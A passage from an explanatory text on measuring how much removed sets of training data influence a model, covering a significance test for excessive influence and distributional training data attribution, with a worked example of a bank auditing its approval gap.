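For sets of fixed size in heavy-tailed data, they use the Fréchet distribution, under which very large influences are more common.

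One application concerns a finding that rugged terrain benefits African economies. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho changes the relevant coefficient by 0.046. With $a=0.036$ and $b=0.007$, the p-value is about 0.21, so this influence is not unusual. Removing only the Seychelles changes the coefficient by 0.077, with a p-value below 0.001.

The group comparisons show that reversing a coefficient's sign is not the same as having excessive influence. Removing the 77 law students mentioned earlier reversed a coefficient, but their influence was consistent with ordinary variation. A smaller set of 17 students had excessive influence (p = 0.019), though it only moved the same coefficient from −0.041 to −0.022. On Adult, neither of the two sets of 325 people that shifted the coefficient for being male had excessive influence.

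The test accounts for the search among all sets of one size, but the bank still has to correct for multiple tests if it tries several sizes or coefficients. The test also doesn't cover the approval gap of a classifier. For that, the bank could try a rough simulation in which it draws new labels from the model's predicted probabilities, retrains, repeats the search, and checks how often the largest influence is at least as large as the one found in the real data.

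### The trained model as a random variable

If training is random, removing a file from the training data changes the distribution of possible models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the difference between the distributions of a measurement of the model with and without the file. The difference can be in the mean, the variance, or the whole distribution, which is compared using the Wasserstein distance.

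In a small regression task, the example that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the distribution of predictions. Removing the latter moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. On handwritten digits, the method found examples that affected the variance much more than the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted effects.

A file can therefore affect a disparity without changing the average gap. Suppose the gap has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across training runs, and that removing one branch's files doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean. If the gaps are normally distributed, the chance that a newly trained model has a gap above 0.10 rises from 0.6% to 10.6%. The branch's files make a large gap less likely, but an estimate of their average influence would be zero.

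The bank can approximate the new distribution without retraining by training several models on the full data and shifting each by its own influence estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions are the long-run limit of a more exact method that differentiates through every training step. The proof has technical conditions but does not require a loss with a single minimum, which helps explain why influence functions can work for neural networks.

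They also argue that noise in retraining is often mistaken for error in influence functions. If removing one file shifts the mean gap by 0.001 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, the bank would need about 6,300 runs with the file and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a branch whose removal shifts the gap by 0.02, 16 runs of each kind would be enough.

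Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, turn this idea into a score for how easily someone could tell models trained with a subset from models trained without it. If both sets of results follow bell curves with the same spread, the score is the distance between the means in standard deviations, so the branch would score 1 and the single file 0.05. In their experiments, standard influence methods ranked examples inconsistently when the order of the data changed, while their method, which estimates the score from one training run, was mostly consistent. They tested it on digits and on finding planted examples in a language model's training data, but not on disparities.

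All of this concerns models that the bank might train. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this from asking how one particular model would have turned out with different data. To find out which files widened the gap in its deployed model, the bank should change only the data and keep the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice fixed.
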